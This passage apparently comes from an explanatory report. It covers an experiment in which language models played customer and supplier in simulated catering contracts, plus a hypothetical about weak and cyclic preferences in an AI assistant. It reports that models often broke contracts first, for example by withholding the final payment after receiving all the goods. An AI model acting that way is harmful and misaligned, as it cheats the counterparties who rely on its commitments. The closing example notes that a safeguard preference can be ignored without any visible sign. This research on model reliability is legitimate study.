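Sajja and Zimmermann also tested whether language models keep contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played customer and supplier in simulated 11-week catering contracts. Against a program that kept the contract as long as they did, the models broke it first in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. When the prompt told the models not to break the contract first, or gave them incentives to keep it, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

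The experiment doesn't quite support Sajja and Zimmermann's interpretation of the breaches as a failure to follow through resolutely. The prompt told the models to maximise their own utility, the contract was already in force, and the program on the other side couldn't see their plans, so a resolute agent with the same goal would also have planned to cheat. The suppliers' breaches are more informative about whether the models carried out their plans. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 percent of suppliers'. Many of the suppliers' other breaches may have been failures to do what the model intended.

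### A weak preference that a policy can ignore

The following example is an inference from the earlier results on cyclic preferences, and no experiment has tested it. Suppose an AI assistant prefers writing a one-page report to a two-page one, and a two-page report to a three-page one, each with a strength of 10. It also prefers three pages to one, with a strength of 1, because the longer report leaves nothing out.

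The assistant could follow either of two policies, both of which begin by discarding every souring. One ignores the weak preference and always produces a single page. The other uses Fishburn's lottery to give all three preferences their weight, and produces one page 48 percent of the time, three pages 48 percent of the time and two pages the remaining 4 percent. The weak preference makes a large difference to the reports, but an exploiter can't extract a payment under either policy. If a designer had added that preference as a safeguard against omissions, the assistant's success in avoiding money pumps would not show whether the safeguard still worked.
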